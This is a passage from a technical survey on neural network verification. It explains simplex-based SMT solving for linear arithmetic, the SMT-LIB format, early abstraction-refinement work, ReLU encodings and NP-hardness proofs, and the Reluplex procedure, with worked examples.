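The first step gives a name to every sum in the formula. In the example, x + y becomes a new variable s, a *slack variable*, and the formula becomes

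s = x + y ∧ (x ≥ 1 ∨ y ≥ 1) ∧ s ≤ 1 ∧ x ≥ 1/2 ∧ y ≥ 1/2.

Every atomic formula outside the equation now compares one variable with a constant. Such equations form the *tableau*, in which each row expresses one *basic* variable in terms of the *nonbasic* variables. Here s is basic, and x and y are nonbasic.

For each variable, the solver also stores a current value and lower and upper bounds, either of which may be infinite. The current values always satisfy the equations, and the nonbasic variables always stay within their bounds, so only basic variables can be out of bounds.

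At the start x, y and s are all 0. The search above then looks like this from inside the theory solver:

- The bound s ≤ 1 already holds.
- The bound x ≥ 1/2 does not hold, so x rises to 1/2 and s follows to 1/2.
- The bound y ≥ 1/2 makes y rise to 1/2 and s to 1. Every bound holds, and this is the solution from step 2 of the search.
- The guess x ≥ 1 makes x rise to 1 and s to 3/2, which is above its upper bound of 1.

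To lower s, the solver would have to lower x or y, but both are at their lower bounds, so no solution exists. The conflicting bounds x ≥ 1, y ≥ 1/2 and s ≤ 1 are the constraints a, c and e from which the engine built its conflict clause.

Backtracking now takes almost no computation. The solver restores the old lower bound of x, which is 1/2, and goes back to the values from the last successful check. Those values satisfy every earlier set of constraints in the same branch, since each earlier set is a subset of the constraints checked. The tableau does not have to change.

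### Repairing a bound with a pivot

Often a nonbasic variable does have room to move, and then the solver can repair the violation. Its procedure, for a basic variable that is below its lower bound, is:

1. Look in the variable's row for a nonbasic variable that can raise it. This is one with a positive coefficient that is below its upper bound, or one with a negative coefficient that is above its lower bound.
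2. If there is none, report that the constraints are unsatisfiable.
3. Otherwise *pivot*: solve the row for the nonbasic variable, substitute the result into the other rows, and so exchange the roles of the two variables. Set the violated variable to its bound and recalculate the basic variables.
4. Repeat until no basic variable is out of bounds.

The solver handles a variable above its upper bound in the same way, with the directions reversed. If several variables qualify at any point, it takes the first in a fixed order. This rule, called Bland's rule, guarantees that the procedure cannot cycle forever.

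Dutertre and de Moura illustrate the procedure with two slack variables, s1 = −x + y and s2 = x + y. The search adds the constraints x ≤ −4, x ≥ −8 and s1 ≤ 1 in that order.

| Moment | Tableau | x | y | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | s1 = −x + y, s2 = x + y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after x ≤ −4 and x ≥ −8 | s1 = −x + y, s2 = x + y | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| after s1 ≤ 1 | y = x + s1, s2 = 2·x + s1 | −4 | −3 | 1 | −7 |

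For the first two constraints, the solver only has to set x to −4 and update s1 and s2. The constraint s1 ≤ 1 then fails, because s1 is 4. Raising x would lower s1, but x is at its upper bound. Lowering y would also lower s1, and y has no lower bound, so the solver pivots s1 with y. The row for s1 becomes y = x + s1, and substituting this into the other row gives s2 = x + (x + s1) = 2·x + s1. With s1 set to 1, y becomes −3 and s2 becomes −7.

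Now suppose that the search adds s2 ≥ −3. The current value of s2, −7, is too low. Both coefficients in the row s2 = 2·x + s1 are positive, so raising s2 requires raising x or s1, but both are at their upper bounds. No other values would help, because x ≤ −4 and s1 ≤ 1 imply that s2 is at most 2·(−4) + 1 = −7. The explanation consists of x ≤ −4, s1 ≤ 1 and s2 ≥ −3. It omits x ≥ −8, which the conflict does not depend on. It is minimal, since dropping any of the three constraints would make the other two satisfiable.

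Multiplying the constraints by the coefficients 2 and 1 in that row and adding the results gives a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every unsatisfiable system of linear inequalities, and later work on checkable proofs relies on them.

### Strict inequalities

The procedure so far handles only ≤ and ≥, but a search often produces strict inequalities, even if the original formula has none. In step 6 of the example, the engine set a to false. Since a stands for x ≥ 1, this asserts x < 1.

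Dutertre and de Moura treat x < 1 as x ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is a sufficiently small positive number. The solver does not choose a value for δ during the search. It stores every bound and value as a pair (c, k), which means c + k·δ. It adds pairs component by component and compares them by c first, then by k if the c values are equal. The coefficients in the tableau remain rational numbers.

For example, the constraints x > 0 and x < 1 become the bounds x ≥ δ and x ≤ 1 − δ. The solver sets x to δ and finds that both bounds hold, since (0, 1) is smaller than (1, −1). At the end it replaces δ with a positive fraction small enough for all the constraints, which here can be any fraction up to 1/2. A suitable fraction always exists because there are finitely many constraints.

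Query A from the running example needs this treatment. It requires an output y > 1, but the network's constraints imply y ≤ 1. The strict bound becomes y ≥ 1 + δ, and the solver reports a contradiction because 1 + δ is greater than 1.

A solver can replace the constraint t ≠ 0 with the clause t < 0 ∨ t > 0 and let the Boolean engine choose between the two cases. This adds a case split but avoids testing whether the other constraints force t to be 0. On some problems, an earlier solver, Simplics, spent up to 30% of its time on such tests. After the change, Simplics solved six benchmark problems that it could not solve before.

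### How much faster it was

Dutertre and de Moura ran a prototype and several competitors on every problem in four divisions of a public benchmark library, with a limit of one hour per problem. The divisions covered linear and difference constraints over the reals and the integers. Four of the solvers accepted all 1,343 problems that the prototype ran on and make an instructive comparison:

| Solver | Method for linear arithmetic | Solved | Not solved |
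|---|---|---|---|
| CVC Lite | Fourier–Motzkin elimination | 571 | 772 |
| MathSAT 3.3.1 | simplex with changing rows | 1,109 | 234 |
| Yices | simplex with changing rows | 1,114 | 229 |
| prototype | simplex with fixed rows | 1,281 | 62 |

The prototype also took less than 40% of Yices's total time. The solvers differ in more than their arithmetic, so the gap between the first row and the others is not due to Fourier–Motzkin elimination alone. The comparison with Yices is more informative because the same laboratory wrote both programs. Dutertre and de Moura credit the gain to fast backtracking and to simplifying the equations before the search, and say that theory propagation also had a big impact.

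The new solver uses a fast form of propagation that finds only some consequences, because in an earlier experiment with Simplics this worked clearly better than deriving every consequence, which was too slow, or deriving none. The solver computes bounds from the rows. From s = x + y, s ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1/2 it derives x ≤ 1/2, which settles the example formula without a guess.

According to *Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT*, this design became the core of linear arithmetic in nearly every leading SMT solver, including CVC4, MathSAT, Yices and Z3. The paper also notes that the procedure converges slowly on some problems because each pivot repairs one variable without regard to the others. It proposes choosing pivots that reduce the total amount by which variables violate their bounds, as traditional simplex algorithms do. For neural networks, the most important extension was Reluplex,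 which added ReLU to the procedure in 2017.

### A common language for solvers

Comparisons like the one above require all the solvers to accept the same problems and interpret them in the same way. According to SMT-LIB's *Credits*, Silvio Ranise and Cesare Tinelli started SMT-LIB for this purpose in 2002, after a proposal by Alessandro Armando. It aimed to describe theories precisely, promote a common input and output language, and collect benchmarks. A yearly competition, SMT-COMP, has used the benchmarks since 2005.

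An SMT-LIB theory has a name and a signature, and a description that fixes what the symbols mean. A *logic* in the SMT-LIB sense, such as QF_LRA, pairs one or more theories with a restriction on the formulas. The example formula looks like this in the SMT-LIB language, which writes each operator before its arguments:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const y Real)
(assert (or (>= x 1) (>= y 1)))
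(assert (<= (+ x y) 1))
(assert (>= x 0.5))
(assert (>= y 0.5))
(check-sat)
```

A solver for this logic should answer "unsat". Without the first assertion it should answer "sat", and a further command makes it print values for x and y. The answer also depends on the declared types. For example, x + x = 1 is satisfiable if x has type Real but not if it has type Int.

SMT-LIB 2.0, released in 2010, added a command language. A program can assert formulas, check whether they are satisfiable, retract some of them and check again, which suits a verifier that sends many similar queries. Because the commands do not depend on a particular solver, a user can switch solvers without rewriting the queries.

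The current version of SMT-LIB, 2.7, first appeared in February 2025 and had its latest release in March 2026. It lets assertions use types with parameters and adds a theory of maps, so that formulas can treat functions as values. In the reference document, Barrett and colleagues count more than 400,000 benchmarks and state that the great majority of current SMT solvers accept the format. They designed version 2.7 to ease the move to version 3, whose logic will be higher-order. Tinelli wrote on the project's mailing list in March 2026, in reply to Kristoffer's *Question about the current state of SMT-LIB 3*, that version 3 had no official reference yet, although work on it had advanced substantially.

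The signature of each theory is machine-readable, so a program can check that + has arguments of the right type, but the meaning of + is described only in English. This causes little trouble for real arithmetic, since people agree on what addition of real numbers is. Agreement is harder to reach for the operations in a neural network file, which later caused difficulty for VNN-LIB, the counterpart of SMT-LIB for networks.

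## Writing networks and their properties as formulas, 2010 to 2017

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a solver for Boolean combinations of arithmetic constraints to check a trained neural network. They knew of no earlier attempt. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats their paper as the start of the field.

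Pulina and Tacchella's network predicts the position of an industrial robot arm's hand along one axis, in metres, from the angles of the arm's six joints. It has a single hidden layer of three units. They trained it on 141 examples from a simulator of the arm, and in all of them the hand stayed between −0.35 m and 0.35 m, the region considered safe. They wanted to prove that the network's prediction also stays within fixed bounds for every combination of joint angles in the input range.

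This has the same form as Query A, the running example in which the output must not exceed 1. But the hidden units used the logistic function σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) instead of ReLU. This function is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. No formula of linear real arithmetic (LRA) defines it, so Pulina and Tacchella replaced it with a coarser approximation.

### Boxes around a curve

The logistic function is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over any interval of length p. Pulina and Tacchella divide the horizontal axis into intervals of length p and put a box of height p/4 over each one, with its bottom at the curve's value at the left end. With p = 0.5, for instance, the box over the interval from 0 to 0.5 extends from 0.5 to 0.625, and the curve rises from 0.5 to about 0.622. One box is enough for each of the two tails, where the curve is within p/4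 of 0 or 1.

The abstract network allows a hidden unit to return any value in the box above its input. This is a Boolean combination of linear constraints, which the solver HySAT could process. Since the boxes contain the curve, every output of the real network is also a possible output of the abstract one. If the abstract network cannot leave the bounds, neither can the real one. The reverse does not hold, because the abstract network may leave the bounds at a point inside a box that is not on the curve. Pulina and Tacchella's program, NeVer, therefore works in a loop:

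1. HySAT searches for inputs with which the abstract network can leave the bounds. If there are none, the real network is safe.
2. If HySAT finds some, it returns an interval for each input. NeVer takes the midpoints and runs the real network on them. If the output is out of bounds, the network is unsafe.
3. If the output is within bounds, the counterexample is *spurious*. NeVer divides p by 1.1, which makes the boxes smaller, and starts again.

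Starting from p = 0.5, NeVer gave these results:

| Bounds on the output (m) | Verdict | Rounds | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The tightest bounds that NeVer could prove were about 64% wider than the safe region. Pulina and Tacchella had left out each training example in turn and predicted it with a network trained on the rest. The root-mean-square error was 0.024 m and the largest error was 0.123 m. These tests did not reveal that for some joint angles the network's prediction was more than 0.55 m from the centre.

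Spurious counterexamples were useful for retraining. Pulina and Tacchella took one, obtained the correct position from the simulator, added it to the training data and trained a new network. After two rounds of this, NeVer could prove bounds of ±0.355 m. When the second round added a random input instead, NeVer could prove only ±0.4 m to ±0.56 m. A simulator is not usually available, so they also tried an automatic version that labels each new example with the network's own output, and this reached ±0.45 m. Retraining is not guaranteed to help, and in some cases adding one example left NeVer unable to confirm bounds it had proved before.

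HySAT took much longer at higher precision. For the easy bounds of ±0.65 m, it needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. At that last setting, the definition cuts the curve into nearly 2,700 pieces for each of the three hidden units.

The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) raises other doubts. If an output must stay in a range, one can cut it off at the limits, and this task doesn't need a network because the position of the hand follows from the joint angles by adding vectors. The post finds more promise in a property from Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up work, which appears to require that inputs close to a training example give outputs close to that example's output.

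### An exact formula for a ReLU network

ReLU networks need no boxes. The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and LRA can describe each piece exactly. The encoding uses two variables for every hidden unit: z for the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and v for the value that leaves it. If u1, …, uk are the outputs of the previous layer, the unit contributes two constraints:

z = a1·u1 + … + ak·uk + b

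(z ≥ 0 ∧ v = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ v = 0)

The numbers a1, …, ak and b are the unit's weights and bias. The two sides of the "or" are the unit's *phases*. In the *active* phase the output equals the input, and in the *inactive* phase the output is 0. An output unit without ReLU contributes only the first constraint.

Once the network's inputs have values, these constraints determine every other variable, layer by layer. The assignments that satisfy them are exactly the runs of the network, at least in real arithmetic. An assignment that satisfies a query is therefore an actual counterexample, so no refinement loop is needed.

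Here is Query A in full:

```
0 ≤ x1 ∧ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ∧ x2 ≤ 1
∧ z1 = x1 − x2 ∧ z2 = x2 ∧ z3 = −x2
∧ ((z1 ≥ 0 ∧ v1 = z1) ∨ (z1 < 0 ∧ v1 = 0))
∧ ((z2 ≥ 0 ∧ v2 = z2) ∨ (z2 < 0 ∧ v2 = 0))
∧ ((z3 ≥ 0 ∧ v3 = z3) ∨ (z3 < 0 ∧ v3 = 0))
∧ y = v1 + v2 − v3
∧ y > 1
```

The bounds on x2 settle two of the three units. Since z2 = x2 is at least 0, the second unit is active and v2 = x2. Since z3 = −x2 is at most 0, v3 is 0 in either phase. This leaves y = v1 + x2 and two cases for the first unit:

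- If it is active, then v1 = x1 − x2, so y = x1. But x1 ≤ 1 and y > 1 contradict each other.
- If it is inactive, then v1 = 0, so y = x2. But x2 ≤ 1 and y > 1 contradict each other.

Query A is therefore unsatisfiable, and this time the proof used only the weights, without knowing that the network computes a maximum.

Three ReLUs have 2^3 = 8 combinations of phases, and the constraints on the inputs already exclude five of them. In general, n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations, although the formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Each ACAS Xu network, for example, has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number.

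In the SMT-LIB language, Katz and colleagues wrote a ReLU with an if-then-else expression, which is equivalent to the disjunction:

```
(assert (= v (ite (>= z 0) z 0)))
```

Solvers for integer programming, which do not accept "or", need another form. One replaces the disjunction with a variable b that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ z + M·(1 − b), v ≤ M·b

If b is 1, the constraints force v = z. If b is 0, they force v = 0 and z ≤ 0. Katz and colleagues used a variant with two such variables for each ReLU. The constant M must be at least as large as any value that z or −z can take, so this encoding needs bounds on z, while the disjunction does not. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that such a constant is only guaranteed to exist if the property bounds every input.

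### Properties of a single run

A query combines the network's formula, abbreviated y = N(x), with a description of the inputs of interest and the outputs that violate the property.

An *output bound* requires the output to stay between two numbers l and h. Pulina and Tacchella's property is of this kind, and its query is

x lies in the input range ∧ y = N(x) ∧ (y < l ∨ y > h).

*Local robustness* concerns a classifier, which has one output per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Take an input a, such as a particular photograph, that the network assigns to class c. The network is robust around a, with radius δ, if it assigns every input close to a to the same class. "Close" usually means that no input value changes by more than δ, and the query for a network with m classes is

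a_i − δ ≤ x_i ≤ a_i + δ for every i ∧ y = N(x) ∧ (y_j ≥ y_c for some j ≠ c).

"For every" and "for some" range over finitely many indices here, so they abbreviate a long "and" and a long "or" rather than quantifiers. The distance cannot be Euclidean, because LRA cannot express sums of squares of variables. Repeating the query with different values of δ can narrow down the largest radius at which the network is robust around a.

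Albarghouthi gives an example of *consistency*. A network that recognises how objects are arranged should not output that A is on top of B, B is on top of C and C is on top of A. If the network has an output for each relation, a violation is a conjunction of three conditions on a single run.

The properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for ACAS Xu combine bounds on inputs with comparisons between outputs. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which the intruder appears, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of 45 networks to use. The five outputs are scores for the advisories, and unlike in most classifiers, the lowest score wins. Write y1 for the score of "clear of conflict", y2 and y3 for weak left and weak right, and y4 and y5 for strong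 left and strong right. Three of the ten properties are:

| Situation | Requirement | Violation in the query |
|---|---|---|
| intruder at least 55,947.691 feet away, own speed at least 1,145 feet per second, intruder's speed at most 60 | score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | y1 > 1500 |
| intruder directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | y1 ≤ y2 ∧ y1 ≤ y3 ∧ y1 ≤ y4 ∧ y1 ≤ y5 |
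| intruder 250 to 400 feet away, approaching from the left | "strong right" has the lowest score | y1 ≤ y5 ∨ y2 ≤ y5 ∨ y3 ≤ y5 ∨ y4 ≤ y5 |

In the queries, "directly ahead" means an angle between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, and "approaching" is a condition on the heading and the speeds.

It is easy to write a formula that is too strict. Another of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it, but Katz and colleagues later judged the violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may score "clear of conflict" badly even when the intruder is far away.

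These properties are still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 queries, which cover four properties on all 45 networks and six properties on one network each.

### Properties that compare two runs

Some requirements relate a network's outputs for two inputs, neither of which is fixed in advance. A query for such a requirement needs two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate variables.

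*Monotonicity* is an example. A network that estimates the price of a flat should not lower its estimate when the floor area increases and everything else stays the same. If x1 is the floor area, the query is

x1 ≤ x1′ ∧ x_i = x_i′ for every other i ∧ y = N(x) ∧ y′ = N(x′) ∧ y > y′.

The running example satisfies this property. In every combination of phases, v2 − v3 equals x2, so only the first unit in each copy matters:

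| First unit, run on x | First unit, run on x′ | y | y′ | Why y > y′ is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 | x1′ | x1 ≤ x1′ |
| active | inactive | x1 | x2 | the phases require x1′ < x2 ≤ x1, which contradicts x1 ≤ x1′ |
| inactive | active | x2 | x1′ | the second phase requires x1′ ≥ x2 |
| inactive | inactive | x2 | x2 | the outputs are equal |

*Global robustness*, as Katz and colleagues define it, also needs two copies of the network. It requires that if each input value differs by at most δ between the two copies, each output score differs by at most ε. The definition compares scores instead of labels because any useful classifier gives more than one label, and inputs on either side of the boundary between two labels can be arbitrarily close.

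Local robustness also compares two inputs, but it needs only one copy of the network. The input a is fixed, so one can run the network on a beforehand and write the resulting class into the query. The same method works for monotonicity around a fixed input. The 2026 competition includes such a property for networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last.

A second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs and so squares the number of phase combinations, from 8 to 64 in the running example. Global robustness is even harder to prove because its inputs are not confined to a small region, and Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

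### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

A better algorithm might avoid this growth. But Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is as hard as *3-SAT*, a standard NP-complete problem, and their proof, with a later correction, settles the matter unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. An instance of 3-SAT is a propositional formula made of clauses with three literals each, such as this example from Sälzer and Lange:

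(X0 ∨ X1 ∨ X2) ∧ (¬X0 ∨ X1 ∨ ¬X2) ∧ (¬X1 ∨ X2 ∨ X3).

The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false makes the formula true. To turn it into a question about a network, give the network one input per propositional variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable ¬X becomes 1 − x. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

If all three literals are 0, this is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. The network's output y is the sum over all clauses, so y equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.

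If X1 and X2 are true and the others are false, the example gives y = 3, and the formula is true. If only X1 is true, the last clause gives 0, so y = 2.

The construction is still incomplete because the network accepts any real number as an input. If every input is 1/2, then every literal is 1/2, the three literals of each clause add up to 3/2, and every clause gives 1. The query would then be satisfiable even for contradictory formulas. The network therefore needs extra units that force each input to be 0 or 1.

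Katz and colleagues added such units, but Sälzer and Lange found that they do not work, because they let through every input between 0 and 1, including 1/2. Katz and colleagues repaired the proof in an extended version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange offer another repair, which computes

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

for each input x and requires the result to be 0. The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and 1/2, so the result is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. With this change, the query is satisfiable exactly when the propositional formula is. A fast verifier for ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT, which makes the verification problem *NP-hard*.

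Deciding whether a query is satisfiable is also in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed using the satisfying input as evidence, since one can run the network on it and check the output. Sälzer and Lange objected that this argument is incomplete without a proof that the input can be short. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and even a fraction might be too long to write down in polynomial time.

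They used the phases as evidence instead, which takes one bit per ReLU and leaves only a linear program to solve, much as in the earlier argument for quantifier-free LRA. If this linear program has a solution, it also has one in fractions of polynomial length, which completes the original argument. The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If a constant bounds that number, it also bounds the number of phase combinations, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs and weights there are.

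### How simple a hard network can be

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) and its extended 2022 version show that the hardness of reachability does not depend on an unusual architecture. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, even if the property only bounds individual inputs and outputs.

The proof merges all the parts above into one layer. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network computes

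- the sum of ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) over all n inputs,
- minus the sum of ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) over all m clauses.

The query restricts each input to values between 0 and 1 and requires the output to be n/2. Each input contributes at most 1/2, and contributes exactly 1/2 only at 0 or 1. Each clause subtracts a positive amount unless it is true. The output can therefore be n/2 only if all inputs are 0 or 1 and all clauses are true. For the example formula, the network has 11 ReLUs and the required output is 2. The output is 2 when X1 and X2 are set to true, 1 when only X1 is set to true, and 0 when every input is 1/2.

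The problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d, for any positive fractions c and d. It is also NP-hard if each ReLU has only one input with a nonzero weight, provided that the network may also contain units without ReLU.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a network trained on real data may be easier to verify than one built from a logic puzzle. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues list among the benchmarks of the 2026 competition, tests verifiers on 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable propositional formulas turned into ReLU networks. The correct answers are known, which is unusual in the competition. For most other queries, the organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but they have no independent way to confirm that none exists.

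### What general solvers could handle

Any SMT solver for LRA can in principle decide all the queries in this section. However, Tacchella (2011), in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, reported that the formulas from small networks were hard for the best solvers of the time, and that this limited which networks one could verify.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the difficulty to the disjunctions. Until the Boolean engine of a DPLL(T) solver chooses a phase for a unit, the simplex procedure has no constraint connecting z with v. In Query A, it could then give v1 any value, so nothing would contradict y > 1. The solver may have to fix the phases of many units before it finds a conflict.

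Some researchers avoided the disjunctions by giving up part of the guarantee. According to Katz and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues (2016) looked for counterexamples only in a neighbourhood so small that no ReLU changes phase, which reduces the search to a linear program. Huang and colleagues (2016) checked finitely many points in the neighbourhood of an input, so their proofs hold only if those points represent all the others.

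At the start of 2017, the common view was that general-purpose SMT solvers could verify only tiny networks. Katz and colleagues wrote that verifying neural networks was beyond the reach of these solvers, and that even tools built for neural networks had handled only very small ones, such as networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

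## Reluplex adds ReLU to the theory, 2017

General-purpose SMT solvers struggled with neural networks partly because linear real arithmetic (LRA) has no symbol for ReLU, so each unit had to be encoded as a disjunction. Katz and colleagues added a ReLU symbol to the theory and extended the simplex algorithm to handle it. They called the result Reluplex, from "ReLU" and "simplex".

### A theory with a ReLU predicate

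The new theory keeps the real numbers as its domain and adds one binary predicate symbol, ReLU. It also fixes the symbol's meaning, so that ReLU(x, y) is true exactly when y = max(0, x).

A hidden unit with input z and output v now contributes a linear equation for z and the atomic formula ReLU(z, v). Query B, which asks whether the running example's output can reach 1/2, becomes a plain conjunction:

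```
0 ≤ x1 ∧ x1 ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x2 ∧ x2 ≤ 1
∧ z1 = x1 − x2 ∧ z2 = x2 ∧ z3 = −x2
∧ ReLU(z1, v1) ∧ ReLU(z2, v2) ∧ ReLU(z3, v3)
∧ y = v1 + v2 − v3
∧ y ≥ 1/2
```

The new symbol does not make the theory more expressive, because the disjunction of the two phases already defines it in LRA. Replacing every ReLU atom with that disjunction gives an LRA formula with the same satisfying assignments. The extended theory is therefore decidable, and any LRA solver can decide its formulas after this translation.

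Adding ReLU to the theory moves the work of handling ReLUs, the hard part of the problem, from the Boolean engine to the theory solver. Deciding a conjunction takes polynomial time in LRA, but it is NP-complete in the extended theory, because a single conjunction there can contain a whole network and a property of it.

The theory solver must still split into cases sometimes, because the extended theory is not convex in Nelson and Oppen's sense. For example, ReLU(x, y) ∧ w = 0 implies y = x ∨ y = w, but neither equation alone. However, the solver can now choose when to split, and it can look for a solution first.

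### The rules of the calculus

Simplex allows variables to be out of bounds while it searches for a solution. Reluplex also allows a ReLU's input z and output v to be inconsistent during the search. For example, z may be 0 while v is 1/2, although ReLU(0) = 0. Such a pair is called *broken*, and the solver tries to repair it the same way it repairs a violated bound.

Katz and colleagues present the procedure as a set of rules, each of which the solver may apply when its condition holds. Pivoting here only swaps the roles of two variables, and a separate rule changes variables' values.

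| Rule | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | a basic variable is out of bounds, and a nonbasic variable in its row has room to correct it | the two variables exchange roles |
| Update | a nonbasic variable is out of bounds | it moves within its bounds, and the basic variables follow |
| Update-b | a pair is broken, z is nonbasic and v ≥ 0 | z takes the value of v |
| Update-f | a pair is broken and v is nonbasic | v takes the value max(0, z) |
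| PivotForRelu | z or v is basic | it exchanges roles with a nonbasic variable in its row |
| ReluSplit | the bounds on z allow both signs | the search branches into z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 |
| Failure | a basic variable is out of bounds, and no nonbasic variable has room to correct it | the branch is unsatisfiable |
| ReluSuccess | every bound holds and no pair is broken | the query is satisfiable |

The letters b and f stand for "backward" and "forward" because z connects the unit to the previous layer and v connects it to the next.

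ReluSplit, as published in 2017, changes only the bounds on z. This does not enforce v = max(0, z), since z = 0 and v = 1/2 satisfy the new bound z ≥ 0. A correct split also adds the equation v = z in the active branch and the bound v ≤ 0 in the inactive one.

### Query B without a case split

The solver starts with every variable at 0. The basic variables are z1, z2, z3 and y, and their rows are the four equations of the query. The outputs v1, v2 and v3 have a lower bound of 0, and z1, z2 and z3 have no bounds. Only y violates its bound, since it is 0 but must be at least 1/2.

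| Step | Rule | Row that changes | Values that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pivot y with v1 | v1 = y − v2 + v3 | none |
| 2 | Update y | none | y = 1/2, v1 = 1/2 |
| 3 | PivotForRelu, z1 with x1 | x1 = z1 + x2 | none |
| 4 | Update-b on the first unit | none | z1 = 1/2, x1 = 1/2 |
| 5 | ReluSuccess | none | none |

After step 2 every bound holds, but the first ReLU is violated because z1 is 0 and v1 is 1/2. Both variables are basic, so neither can change directly. Step 3 makes z1 nonbasic, and step 4 then sets it to the value of v1. The other two ReLUs hold because their variables are all still 0.

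The solver has found x1 = 1/2, x2 = 0 and y = 1/2 without choosing a phase for any of the three units. Running the network on this input confirms the answer, since the larger of 1/2 and 0 is 1/2.

### When repairs do not end

Repairs alone would never prove that Query A, which asks whether the output can exceed 1, has no solution. To keep the numbers simple, we replace y > 1 with y ≥ 1.1 and suppose that the solver has used the bounds on x2 to settle the second and third units, which leaves y = v1 + x2 and z1 = x1 − x2.

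| Action | x1 | x2 | z1 | v1 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| raise y to 1.1 by raising v1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | broken pair |
| set z1 to the value of v1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | x1 is above 1 |
| lower x1 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | broken pair |
| set v1 to the value of z1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | broken pair |
| set v1 to the value of z1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | broken pair |

Lowering v1 forces x2 up to keep y at 1.1, and the higher x2 lowers z1 again. As long as x1 is 1 and y is 1.1, z1 equals v1 − 0.1, so it can never equal v1.

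Katz and colleagues therefore counted the repairs of each pair, including the pivots that make them possible, and split on a pair when its count reached 5, a threshold they chose by experiment. The first unit reaches 5 in the last row of the table, after three updates and two pivots. After the split, y equals one of the inputs in either phase and cannot exceed 1, so both branches end in Failure, which settles the query.

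The threshold also guarantees that the procedure stops, because simplex with a suitable pivoting rule always finishes, the procedure repairs each pair only a limited number of times before splitting, and no branch needs to split on the same ReLU twice.

The correctness proof uses two facts. First, the rules never change which values satisfy the original equations, and ReluSuccess checks every bound and every pair, so a "satisfiable" answer comes with a real solution. Second, no rule can eliminate a solution from the search. A split on z creates one branch where z is at least 0 and one where z is at most 0, so every solution remains in at least one branch. Failure cannot apply in a branch that contains a solution, so the solver cannot report "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists.

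### Avoiding most of the splits

Many ReLUs never need a split because the solver can work out their phase from bounds. Each row of the tableau gives bounds on its basic variable. For example, z1 = x1 − x2 is at least the lower bound of x1 minus the upper bound of x2. On the original box this lower bound is 0 − 1 = −1, which leaves both phases possible. On the smaller box 0.6 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5, the bound is 0.1, so the first unit is active throughout the box and the solver can treat it as a linear equation.

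Simplex implementations often tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time, but in Reluplex each ReLU that this settles can halve the remaining search. Katz and colleagues tightened the bounds of one variable after every pivot, and those of all rows every few thousand pivots. They found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often settled the rest.

Bounds also reveal conflicts early. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the branch has no solution, and the solver can backjump to the split that caused the conflict.

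Another shortcut shrinks the search space. If z can only be very slightly negative, the solver may ignore the negative values and treat the unit as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query, but if it finds none, the original query may still have one.

### Comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks. The system's developers had first looked up the best advisory in a table of more than 2 GB, whose size raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with the 45 networks, which have six hidden layers each and together take up less than 3 MB. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot cover every input of a network.

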